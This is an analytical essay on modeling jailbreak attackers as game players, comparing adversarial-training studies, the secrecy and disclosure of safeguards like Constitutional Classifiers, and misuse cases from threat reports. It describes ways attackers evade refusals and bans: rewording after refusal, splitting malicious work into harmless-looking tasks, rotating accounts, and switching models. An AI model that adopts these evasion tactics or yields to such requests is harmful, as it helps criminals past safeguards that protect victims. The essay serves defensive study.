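The developer on the left commits to a policy before the attacker chooses a prompt, while the defender on the right chooses an answer after seeing the prompt. A policy that gives the best answer to every prompt achieves the value on the right. No policy can do better, because even the best answer to the most damaging prompt causes that much loss.

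Outside zero-sum games, a defender can do better by committing to a response in advance than by choosing the best reply to each attack. Suppose each attempted jailbreak costs a developer 2 units in staff time, and banning the account costs another 1 in lost fees. Once an attempt has happened, the developer is better off not banning the account. The equilibrium that Wen and colleagues use requires the best reply to every move, so the developer never bans anyone and attackers have no reason to stop. If the developer instead commits to banning accounts and attackers believe it, they may make no attempts.

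### Why the attacker's strategy matters

Paulus and colleagues note that in their equations, the defender's best answer to each prompt doesn't depend on the attacker's strategy. The attacker chooses which prompts to send, but a defender that has the best answer to every prompt doesn't need to predict which ones are likely.

All of a trained model's answers come from the same parameters, so a change that improves one answer may make others worse. The model also trains on only a tiny share of all possible prompts and has to generalize to the rest. The attacker's strategy matters because it determines which prompts the defender trains on.

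In Paulus and colleagues' equations, the ideal defender knows the original seed and whether it was harmful, but the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Suppose someone asks how to switch off a house alarm. Answering is worth 1 if they own the house and −3 if they are a burglar, and refusing is worth 0. The defender should answer only if fewer than a quarter of the people who send this prompt are burglars. If burglars learn to imitate owners, the best response changes, even for a defender with unlimited capacity.

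All three groups tested whether it helps to train the attacker as well. The table gives success rates for attacks from WildJailbreak. The first column covers defenders trained against either a fixed set of attacks or an attacker that didn't learn to attack better.

| Study | Only the defender improves | Both improve |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6% | 8.5% |
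| Wen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 19.8% |

Training the attacker made the defender safer in two of the studies but not in the third, by Wen and colleagues. There it made the defender more useful, so that it answered 94.5 percent of a set of harmless requests instead of 81.2 percent. Wen and colleagues had taught their attacker 20 ways of rewriting requests before the game began, which may explain why further training added little to safety.

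Joint training can also produce more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3 percent of its attacks used the same tactic. When the defender learned too, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent, presumably because the defender kept learning to block whatever had worked.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that if their game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every prompt is safe, as measured by the judge. They assume that a plain refusal always earns zero. The defender could refuse everything, so in equilibrium it earns at least zero. If its average reward for some prompt were negative, the attacker would switch to that prompt, so the two strategies would not be in equilibrium.

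This guarantee covers only the average reward for each prompt. Suppose the attacker always uses prompt A, for which the best answer is a refusal worth 0. If given prompt B, the defender would answer well two-thirds of the time, for a reward of 1, and harmfully one-third of the time, for a reward of −1. Its average reward for B would be 1/3, so the attacker prefers A, and the harmful answers don't lower the defender's reward because B is never used. This is a Nash equilibrium even though a third of the answers to B would be harmful. Wen and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the defender to give the best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never uses, so that every answer it might give is safe.

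A model that refuses every request satisfies the safety condition in both theorems without any training game, so an equilibrium is mainly of interest as a way to combine safety with useful answers. Neither group claims to compute one exactly. Liu and colleagues say an equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and Wen and colleagues call it generally intractable for large language models.

Han and Zhu use a weaker condition, which they call a local ε-equilibrium. A blocked prompt meets it if the average success rate of similar prompts is at most ε. If one similar prompt in a hundred succeeds, the average is only 0.01, but an attacker who tries them all will get through. Their defense blocks prompts that closely resemble earlier successful attacks or attacks it has simulated. On DeepSeek-V3, it cut the average number of jailbreaks in 200 rounds from 79.0 to 39.4, so many prompts still worked.

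### Testing against other attackers

The equilibrium proofs assume the attacker can switch to any prompt, but a trained attacker can find only some of them because it has a particular starting point and a limited amount of training. AdvGame also penalizes it for moving too far from its original way of writing. If the attacker stops improving, the developer learns that this attacker can't find anything better with this training, though a different attacker might.

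The attacker trained in AdvGame, given ten tries per request, succeeded against the AdvGame Qwen model 11.3 percent of the time. GCG, a program that uses gradients to find attacks that are often unreadable, succeeded 25.3 percent of the time, slightly more than the 23.4 percent it achieved against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues deliberately left unreadable attacks out of training and suggest filtering them, but Zhan and colleagues found that adaptive attacks can get past such filters.

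The training did carry over to other readable attacks. PAIR and TAP are programs that use a language model to revise a prompt after each failure, and neither was used in training. Against the Qwen model, AdvGame cut PAIR's success rate from 45.0 to 7.2 percent and TAP's from 48.8 to 10.0 percent.

Wen and colleagues report that their game gradually reached an equilibrium, because it was harder for attackers from later stages of training to improve against the defender. But an outside program that plans attacks over several messages still succeeded on 85.4 percent of harmful requests when it could try ten strategies for each, down from 94.9 percent before training.

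The figures for AdvGame and MAGIC come from the teams that built them. Both teams also tested Self-RedTeam by running PAIR on the Qwen2.5-7B model that Liu and colleagues released.

| Who ran the test | Success against the original model | Success against Self-RedTeam | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 30.5% | 18.5% | 39% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 45.0% | 37.2% | 17% |
| Wen and colleagues | 44.4% | 31.9% | 28% |

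Both rival teams found that Self-RedTeam helps, but less than Liu and colleagues reported. Differences in judges and settings may explain part of the gap. The rivals also had an interest in a weak result for Self-RedTeam, but that makes their finding of an improvement more reliable.

Even these tests used general attack programs that nobody had adapted to the defense being tested. Wang and colleagues report that six such methods succeeded only 1.3 to 3.0 percent of the time against their trained Qwen model. The same methods succeeded at most 16.2 percent of the time against Circuit Breakers, a defense that Nasr and colleagues broke every time with an adaptive search. The low rates against the Qwen model are therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against an attack designed for it.

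## Secrecy and disclosure of AI safeguards

An attacker who knows how a safeguard works can design an attack for it instead of relying on general methods. Developers therefore have a reason to say little about their safeguards, but researchers need the same information to find weaknesses before attackers do. A developer can decide separately whether to disclose each detail, because some details are harder to hide and some are easier to change after a leak.

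### What a developer can hide

| Fact about the safeguard | What an attacker can learn by querying the model | What the developer can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Usually this much, from refusals and answers that break off | Nothing, but the leak costs little |
| Its design | Part of it, such as whether it checks requests, answers or both | Redesign it, which is slow and expensive |
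| Its training data | Which topics it blocks, but rarely the examples themselves | Produce new examples and retrain |
| Its thresholds | Roughly which requests get through | Change them at once, and accept more false alarms or more misses |
| Its test results | His own success rate, if he tries often enough | Nothing, until the safeguard itself changes |
| Its weights (the numbers a network learns in training) | Not the weights, though he can train an imitation on the answers | Retrain, but copies of the old weights remain in use |

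*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's safeguard for its Claude models, which uses two filters. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer while Claude is writing it. The second filter stops the answer as soon as its harmfulness score passes a threshold, so an ordinary user who sees an answer break off can guess that something is checking the output.

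Seeing a filter's scores helps an attacker more than knowing its threshold. Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores above 0.7, and two requests score 0.95 and 0.72. An attacker who can't see the scores learns only that both requests were blocked, while one who can see them also learns that the second came closer to getting through.

Publishing some details of a safeguard gives attackers almost no help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) includes the formula that Anthropic's newer system uses for suspicious conversations. The formula adds 0.55 times the score of a probe, which reads Claude's internal activity, to 0.45 times the score of a separate filter. An attacker who knows the formula still can't calculate either score, because he has access to neither Claude's internal activity nor the filter.

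Publishing a model's weights is the extreme case of disclosure. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports an automated attack with full access to Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights are public. The attack succeeded in 12 of 20 cases against the plain model, and in 6 and 7 of 20 against two defended versions. Its computing budget was large, 50 times the one used on a smaller model. But someone who has the weights can search for a working attack in private, so the developer never sees the failed attempts and has no account to ban.

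### Is there anything like a key?

Kerckhoffs's principle requires a cipher to stay safe when everything except its key is public. A good cipher meets this requirement because its key is random, hard to guess and easy to replace.

No part of an AI safeguard seems to meet all these conditions. A filter's threshold is easy to change, but only a narrow range of settings is usable, because a strict filter blocks ordinary requests and a loose one lets harmful requests through.

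A developer could also train ten filters and draw one at random for each request. The draw is secret and easy to repeat. But a jailbreak that gets past all ten filters works every time, and one that gets past only two has a 20 percent chance of working on each attempt, so an attacker who tries it ten times has an 89 percent chance of at least one success.

Retraining a filter differs from changing a cipher key because every version of the filter has to allow the same harmless requests and block the same harmful ones. Different versions are therefore likely to make some of the same mistakes, and a retrained filter may still miss an old jailbreak.

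Developers use keys, such as passwords, to control who can access a model. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic lets only approved partners use Claude Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards. A password is easy to replace if stolen, but it protects the account and doesn't make a model's safety filter harder to fool.

### Attackers who know more

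The most direct way to measure the value of secrecy is to test one safeguard against attackers who know different amounts about it. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of a filter that Uber uses on its AI agents. The filter compares each request and answer with a list of things the agent is supposed to do. Six language models acted as attackers and could try again after a failure. They knew either the filter's general architecture, its exact model and prompt structure, or the full text of the list.

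Knowing the exact model gave no further advantage to attackers who already knew that the filter was there. Knowing the list helped most, but the most capable attacker still failed more than 85 percent of the time, compared with at least 90 percent in all other cases. That makes the list the closest thing to a key, but it is a poor key because an attacker can guess much of it from the agent's purpose, and the company can't change it freely because it has to match what the agent does.

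These figures probably overstate how well the filter works. The attacking models refused to write between 17 and 71 percent of the first attacks, and a human attacker would not refuse. Pal and colleagues also built the filter they tested.

Secrecy made more difference to MELON, one of the defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Hiding its design cut the attackers' success rate from 95 to 76 percent, so they failed almost five times as often, but most attacks still worked.

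Two comparisons are weak evidence for a general rule, and neither varied what attackers knew about thresholds or training data. Success rates also don't measure how much the missing knowledge slows an attacker, which matters most in the argument for secrecy.

### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is meant to make attackers take longer to find a system's flaws. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue for openness but accept that secrecy may have this effect if the developer first builds the system as well as possible. A counterargument is that users of a public chatbot can learn a lot by querying it, so secrecy delays attackers only in finding what queries can't reveal.

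The next premise is that delay reduces harm. In an earlier example, attackers needed nine days to find a new jailbreak and the developer needed one day to block it, so attackers had a working jailbreak on 10 percent of days. If secrecy doubles the search to 18 days, that share falls to about 5 percent. But secrecy may discourage researchers who would have reported jailbreaks. If the developer then takes two days to notice and block each one, the share returns to 10 percent. Secrecy helps here only if it lengthens the attackers' search by a larger factor than it lengthens the developer's response.

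The argument also holds only if the developer doesn't come to depend on the secret. Hall and colleagues warn that obscurity creates a false sense of security when it is the main protection. A developer can avoid this by giving some testers the full design and measuring how well the safeguard works against them. If it fails only against those testers, the developer knows how much protection a leak would remove.

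Delaying attackers is most useful when a single successful attack can do great harm and the developer can use the time to build a better defense. It is least useful when attackers share what they find, as is true of any hidden defense.

### The case for disclosure

Outside testing is the most common reason for openness. It works only if the people who find flaws report them instead of exploiting them.

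Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, use game theory to study who chooses to look for flaws in open and closed systems. The players are honest researchers, who report flaws, and criminals, who exploit them. Each player picks one system to examine and tries to be the first to find a flaw in it. Closed systems are harder to examine than open ones, and criminals usually gain more from a flaw than researchers do.

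In a fictitious example, finding a flaw is worth 10 to a criminal and 2 to a researcher. Examining the open system costs nothing, but many people are doing it, so each has only a 10 percent chance of being the first to find a flaw. Examining the closed system costs 1, and the chance is 25 percent.

| | Expected gain at the open system | Expected gain at the closed system |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | 1.0 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 |
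| Researcher | 0.2 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |

When the criminal picks the closed system and the researcher picks the open one, secrecy keeps out the person who would have reported the flaw. Park and Park prove that in equilibrium, criminals make a larger share of the discoveries in closed systems than in open ones. If there are enough players, a criminal is also more likely overall to find the flaw first in a closed system. With only a few players, everyone may decide that examining the system is not worth it, and then secrecy can work. But if an average of five people independently choose a system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1 percent.

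The model only partly fits AI safeguards. It assumes that at least some honest researchers can examine an open system without effort, but finding a jailbreak can take many hours even when the design is public. Blocking a reported jailbreak may also leave similar ones still working.

A developer can also change the researcher's choice without publishing anything. If the owner of the closed system offers a prize worth 3, the researcher expects a payoff of 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 from that system, more than the 0.2 from the open one. The prize works in this example because it rewards reporting but not exploitation. A criminal who prefers the prize to exploiting the flaw is no longer a threat.

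Accountability is a separate reason for disclosure. Customers and regulators can't judge a claim that a model is safe without knowing how the developer tested it and how often the safeguard failed. They need these test results more than the details of the safeguard's design. But publishing failures can hurt a developer's business. According to Minval Politika's Russian-language report *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 after officials discovered a jailbreak, and Anthropic then withdrew its most advanced models from the world market for several weeks. Developers who expect such consequences have a motive to hide jailbreaks, so accountability can't depend on voluntary reports alone.

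Disclosure may also deter attackers who learn that a model is well protected. To deter them, the developer only has to announce that the safeguard exists and publish credible test results. The public benefits less than the developer does, because some attackers will use a less protected model instead.

Finally, developers can share defenses. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company built a filter for nuclear weapons questions from a government list of risks. The government had prepared the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a US agency, then checked the filter's results on hundreds of invented prompts. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company planned to share its approach with other developers through an industry group.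 This spreads the defense without publishing the list. But if several companies use the same filter, one jailbreak may work against all of them.

### Three tests of one safeguard

Constitutional Classifiers take their name from a "constitution", a written list of what the filters should allow and block. Language models use the list to produce training examples. Sharma and colleagues published the lists and the training method, but say they left out certain details "to preserve system security".

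Anthropic tested mainly for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, invited testers | 183 active testers, more than 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Four people passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
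| Successor system | 1,736 hours, about 198,000 attempts | One serious breach, no universal jailbreak |

In the first test, the testers knew the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype was far too strict for everyday use, because it would have refused about 44 percent of the ordinary requests to Claude.

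The test also uncovered a mistake in how Anthropic had set the system up, which studying the filters' design would not have revealed. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it had worked because the system kept sending a short stretch of text after the filter had flagged the answer.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed all eight questions of the public challenge in the first five days, and that four people did so in the last two. The company paid them $55,000 in total. Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader told participants whether their answers were detailed enough. The company also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas it could normally have responded to the attacks it saw.

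These two tests show that a week of public testing can find something that two months of invited testing of an earlier version did not. They don't show whether openness made the safeguard weaker, because the questions, prizes and numbers of people differed.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that the company was looking only for universal jailbreaks, although a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions also reveals a gap. Sharma and colleagues defend the focus with a simple model in which an attacker needs help with many steps. An attacker with a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps gets all ten only 0.6 percent of the time. They accept that real steps may not be independent. An attacker may also find some of the answers elsewhere, so this figure can understate the danger of a partial jailbreak.

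Cunningham and colleagues counted one serious breach of the successor system in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older type of system. A serious breach is an attack that gets more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the usual detail. The successor system also refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic.

The difference in breaches could be due to chance. If the new system had the older one's breach rate and attempts were independent, testers would have found one breach or none about 12 percent of the time. There is even less evidence that the new system is stronger than the version just before it. That version had five breaches in 569,000 attempts, and at that rate testers would have found one breach or none almost half the time.

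A bounty program can also miss universal jailbreaks. Participants in the program found none against the version just before this one, but expert testers outside the program did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### Disclosure to vetted testers

Developers can share more with a few trusted testers than with the public. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They received early versions of the filters, models with and without protection, details of the architecture, lists of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on forbidden content. They could also see the filters' scores in real time.

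The testers found several universal jailbreaks, and one led Anthropic to restructure the safeguard instead of just blocking that attack. Anthropic says the extra access made the testing more effective. This is plausible, but Anthropic's account doesn't compare these testers with equally skilled ones who lacked the access, and the company chose which findings to describe.

OpenAI has used a similar approach. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) models without guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. AISI staff confirmed that both companies had provided non-public tools and safeguard details.

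Bounties offer another way to control access. In May 2025, Anthropic began an invitation-only program to test the filters on Claude Opus 4, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The program also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums, which can alert Anthropic to attacks its own testers missed.

In Park and Park's model, examining a given system costs everyone the same, so the model doesn't include the option of vetting, which lowers that cost for researchers and keeps it high for criminals. Vetted access can therefore bring much of the benefit of openness without helping criminals in the same way, as long as the testers don't leak what they learn.

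But a small group may miss what a crowd would find, and outsiders have to trust its conclusions. The developer or a government may also withdraw access. Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on September 1, 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by IT Pro. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, although it did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that a later review can still find problems, but not in time for the developer to change the safeguards before launch.

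Regulation could make access more dependable. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Any rule on disclosure needs different terms for regulators and for the public. Regulators need to know a safeguard's weaknesses to check it, but a public report may have to omit them until the developer has fixed them.

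Disclosing a safeguard fully to vetted testers and partly to the public is better than keeping everything secret or publishing everything, provided that the public part includes the failures. Developers lose little by publishing that a safeguard exists, its general design, how much effort testers put in, what they knew and how many breaches they found. They have good reason to withhold filter scores, weights and working jailbreaks that they have not yet blocked. The safety claim should be based on tests by people who know the whole design, so that if the design leaks, the developer loses some time but the claim remains true.

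## Which model describes the attackers of deployed AI

The argument for modeling people who attack AI systems as players in a game has four premises:

- Attackers can observe the system.
- They respond to what they see.
- Their aims are not simply the reverse of the developer's.
- Nobody can usefully list the inputs they might send.

If all of this is true, a developer who tests against a fixed list will overrate the safeguards, and one who plans for the most harmful input may prepare for an attack that nobody wants to make.

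However, only the premise about attackers' aims favors a game over robust optimization. Robust optimization already lets the worst outcome depend on the defender's decision, so evidence that attackers watch and react counts against fixed lists but not against robust optimization. Listing inputs is hard for both models, because the leader in a game also has to know what the follower can do.

Most evidence on real attackers comes from the companies they attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and it can't describe attackers it never detected, so the report shows what some attackers do but not how common that behavior is.

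### Watching and reacting

Attackers can learn about safeguards by experimenting. One AI lab wanted to train its own model on Claude's reasoning, a practice called distillation. It sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting the reasoning, and the vast majority failed. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked, so the trial's low success rate was weak evidence of how the larger campaign would go. Anthropic adds that OpenAI has warned of distillation attacks since early 2025 and that Google has published a tracker of them, so the problem isn't limited to Claude.

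Other attackers changed their requests after a refusal. One company was using Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. When Claude identified a document as political defamation, the company negotiated milder wording and continued. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when he split the work into small tasks that looked harmless.

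These attackers respond to defenses, but imperfectly. The staff of three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location with foreign phone numbers and rerouted connections, but repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in their conversations with Claude. A model that allows for near-best responses describes them better than one that assumes exact optimization.

Some attackers also reuse what has worked before. A Russian-speaking criminal found one successful way to attack an AI company, then tried it with slight changes on about thirty such companies in four days. A list of attacks that have succeeded elsewhere would help defend against him, though it wouldn't cover any new attack he came up with.

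### What attackers want

In Han and Zhu's Stackelberg game, a jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and every other result is worth 0 to both. When payoffs are exactly opposed like this, a game adds little to the robust approach.

Real attackers have more specific aims. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) include a job scam, comment spam, covert political influence and deceptive employment schemes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes large-scale extortion and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware. The 2026 cases also include espionage, surveillance of dissidents and weapons development.

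The difference affects what a developer should look for. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Users paid to keep talking, so the studio wanted long, friendly conversations, not instructions for a weapon. According to Anthropic, no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. A developer who looked only for the most harmful answer would have missed this operation, but one who knew that fraudsters wanted many fake companions could have looked for accounts that ran thousands of them.

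Few of the attackers in the threat reports seem to want to harm the developer as an end in itself, which adds to Paulus and colleagues' case against assuming exactly opposed rewards.

### Inputs that nobody can list

Han and Zhu consider their full game impossible to solve because there are too many prompts, so their program explores a sample of them. Modeling the problem as a game doesn't remove this difficulty. Robust optimization doesn't require a list of cases either, since an uncertainty set can include every case that meets some condition. For attacks on language models, the uncertainty set U could contain every attack that an expert can find within a stated number of hours. This set is decision-dependent, because better safeguards make attacks harder to find.

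According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's testers posed as attackers and found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. They also measured how long it took to get answers to requests about biological misuse from two models released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the first model, using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours for the second, using a new jailbreak.

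If U contains all possible prompts, these two models have the same worst case, because the testers got through both times. If U contains only what an expert can find in an hour, the first model fails and the second passes. A robust model can therefore show this improvement only if it limits the attacker's effort.

The comparison covers only two models, and the hours depend on the testers' skill. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer, though a more skilled team might need less. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find for subjects other than biology, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to attack. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, attributes the improvement to companies' effort and investment.

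### When to plan for the worst case

A developer who models attacks as a game has to estimate the attacker's payoffs, sometimes without a good basis for doing so. Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help either medicine or weapons programs, and it doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm. Some researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. Most of the thousands of people employed by Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons program, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

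A filter that blocks certain requests from everyone ignores the user's aims, so it also blocks people who are looking for a cure. Anthropic accepts this drawback for a wide range of biology questions on its recent models, and argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. Such a program again requires part of the game model, because the developer has to judge what type of person is asking.

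A worst-case plan also makes sense when a single successful attack would be a catastrophe. Suppose there are 10,000 potential attackers and a safeguard deters all but 10. If each attack is a fraud that costs its victims $1,000, the total loss falls from $10 million to $10,000. If each attack does $1 billion of damage, the remaining 10 still do $10 billion. In the second case, the developer has to prepare for the few who aren't deterred, and knowing what most attackers want is little help. Planning for the worst doesn't guarantee success, since the institute's testers broke every system, but it doesn't rely on attackers losing interest.

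Finally, some failures involve no attacker. A parent who asks which cleaning products are safe to mix may get a dangerously wrong answer. Nobody chose the question to make the model fail, so there is no attacker's payoff to estimate. The developer can instead require a safe answer for every ordinary wording of the question.

### What an attempt costs

For less extreme harms, a safeguard can be useful even if a determined attacker eventually gets through. Suppose each attempt costs the attacker k and succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. He needs 1/q attempts on average, so his expected cost is k/q. An attack is worthwhile only if the prize V satisfies:

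V > k/q

The table compares two safeguards when an attempt costs $1. (This and the following examples are new calculations with fictitious prices.)

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts | Expected cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 65% | Almost 100% | $10 |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 63% | $1,000 |

An attacker with unlimited attempts is certain to break both safeguards eventually, so a test that measures only whether a defense can fail rates them the same. But someone who would gain $200 from a success will attack only the first system.

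The prize is what the attacker gains from using the model, which may be much less than the whole crime earns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a hacker and a scam network that tried to use AI to make their existing work more efficient. If a scam earns $10,000 with or without AI, and AI saves $500 of labor, V is $500. The second safeguard would keep this scammer from using the model, but the scam would continue.

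The calculation can also overstate the attacker's costs. An attacker who learns from failures raises q as he goes. A universal jailbreak lets him pay for the search once and use the result many times. If each answer is worth $5, a jailbreak that costs $1,000 to find isn't worth finding for one answer, but it is worth $2,500 if he can use it 500 times. If the developer blocks it after 100 answers, it is worth only $500, so fast patching can deter him from searching. That protection fails if someone else publishes a jailbreak he can copy for free.

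The attacker may not pay for his attempts. Anthropic reports that one political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the keys' owners paid for the computing. Automation also reduces the labor each attempt requires. If the cost of an attempt, k, falls from $1 to 1 cent, the developer has to cut its chance of success, q, from 1/1,000 to 1/100,000 to keep the expected cost of a successful attack at $1,000.

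### Adding the cost of a ban

A developer can raise the price of failure by banning accounts. Suppose each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b, and replacing the account costs r. The attacker fails (1 − q)/q times on average before he succeeds, so his expected cost becomes:

k/q + br(1 − q)/q

If one failure in five leads to a ban and a new account costs $20, the expected cost rises from $10 to $46 for the weaker safeguard and from $1,000 to $4,996 for the stronger one. If a new account costs only $1, the expected cost for the stronger safeguard rises to only about $1,200. Bans therefore do most to deter people who can't easily replace their accounts.

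Organized attackers can often keep or regain access to a model despite account bans. The operator of a fake-news service in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. The largest distillation campaign Anthropic has measured used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic attributes it to operators affiliated with Alibaba. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to American models, but the operator regained access within days.

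### Moving to another model

An attacker who finds one model too expensive can switch to another. Suppose a criminal would gain $2,000 with a leading model and $1,500 with a weaker open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Bypassing either model's safeguards costs $10. He chooses the leading model, which leaves him $1,990 instead of $1,490.

If the developer of the leading model raises the attacker's cost to $1,000, the attacker nets only $1,000 there and switches to the open-weight model. He would have switched at any cost above $510, so raising it further has no effect on him. If his crime costs the victims $8,000 with the leading model and $6,000 with the open-weight one, the safeguard prevents $2,000 of harm, but the developer would count an $8,000 reduction from its own records.

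The virologists' platform is clear evidence of such displacement. Its operator sent a competitor's model prompts that Claude would refuse, and ran a test before deployment that failed if any of those prompts reached Claude. Displacement can also happen within one company's products. A researcher who was planning experiments on bird flu used two of Anthropic's weaker models because the filters blocked this work on the stronger ones. Anthropic estimates that the help these models gave was mostly clerical and well below what a stronger model would have given. If this estimate is right, the filters reduced the harm even though they didn't stop the research.

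An attacker who uses several models may be dividing work among them rather than being displaced from one to another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. The dating-app studio divided its work between models, using Claude for conversation and another company's model for pictures. To show displacement, investigators need to know that an attacker changed models because of a refusal, a ban or a higher cost.

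Open-weight models limit what any one developer can do to prevent misuse. According to the UK AI Security Institute, attackers can cheaply remove these models' trained refusals and switch off any separate filter. Banning a user doesn't stop them from running downloaded copies either. A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned him.

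Still, open models tend to be less capable than the best closed ones. The institute cites outside data that put the gap at four to eight months. Strong safeguards on the leading models can therefore delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes widely available at low cost. Governments and companies can use the delay to prepare, but the safeguards can't make it permanent.

### Four types of attacker

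The best model depends on who is attacking. The table is simplified, since a criminal may also use automation and a well-funded group may hire criminals.

| Attacker | Observation and response | Aim | Response to higher costs | Model that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious user | Makes a few attempts, often with a known jailbreak | To see whether it works | Usually gives up | Fixed list of known attacks |
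| Criminal | Rewords requests, splits tasks, replaces accounts | Usually money | Gives up or switches models | Leader-follower game that allows for mistakes |
| Well-funded group | Runs trials and keeps several means of access | Often secret | Often continues | Worst case over all attacks within a large budget |
| Automated attacker | Makes thousands of attempts and may learn from each | Whatever its operator chose | Depends on the price of computing | Repeated game, or worst case within a limit on attempts |

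Threat reports rarely cover curious users, because companies write about more serious cases. The entry for this group is therefore a judgment, based on how little these users have to gain. A fixed list of attacks is a reasonable test for them, since the UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems.

Criminals fit the game model best because they have fairly clear aims and costs affect their choices. The dangerous ones are not necessarily technically skilled, though. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now stood out by how they coordinated the work, which it called orchestration, rather than by their technical skill.

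A well-funded group may value success at far more than any realistic k/q, the expected cost of achieving it. If each attempt costs $1, a developer can deter a group that values success at $10 million only by keeping q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, below one in 10 million. Since the group may also hide its aims, it is safer to assume a worst-case attacker with a generous budget than to guess the group's payoffs.

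An automated attacker has only the aims its operator gives it. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware until they no longer did, but people still chose the targets. In a test, the operator usually rewards the program only for breaking the safeguard, so the robust worst case describes the program well. Outside a test, the developer has to consider what the operator wants.

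All four types of attacker may send requests to the same AI system, and the developer often can't tell them apart, so it is easier to choose an attacker model for each kind of harm than for each type of attacker. For help with biological weapons, the developer can plan for the worst attack within a large budget, whoever makes it. For fraud and spam, it makes more sense to estimate what attackers gain and raise their costs above that.
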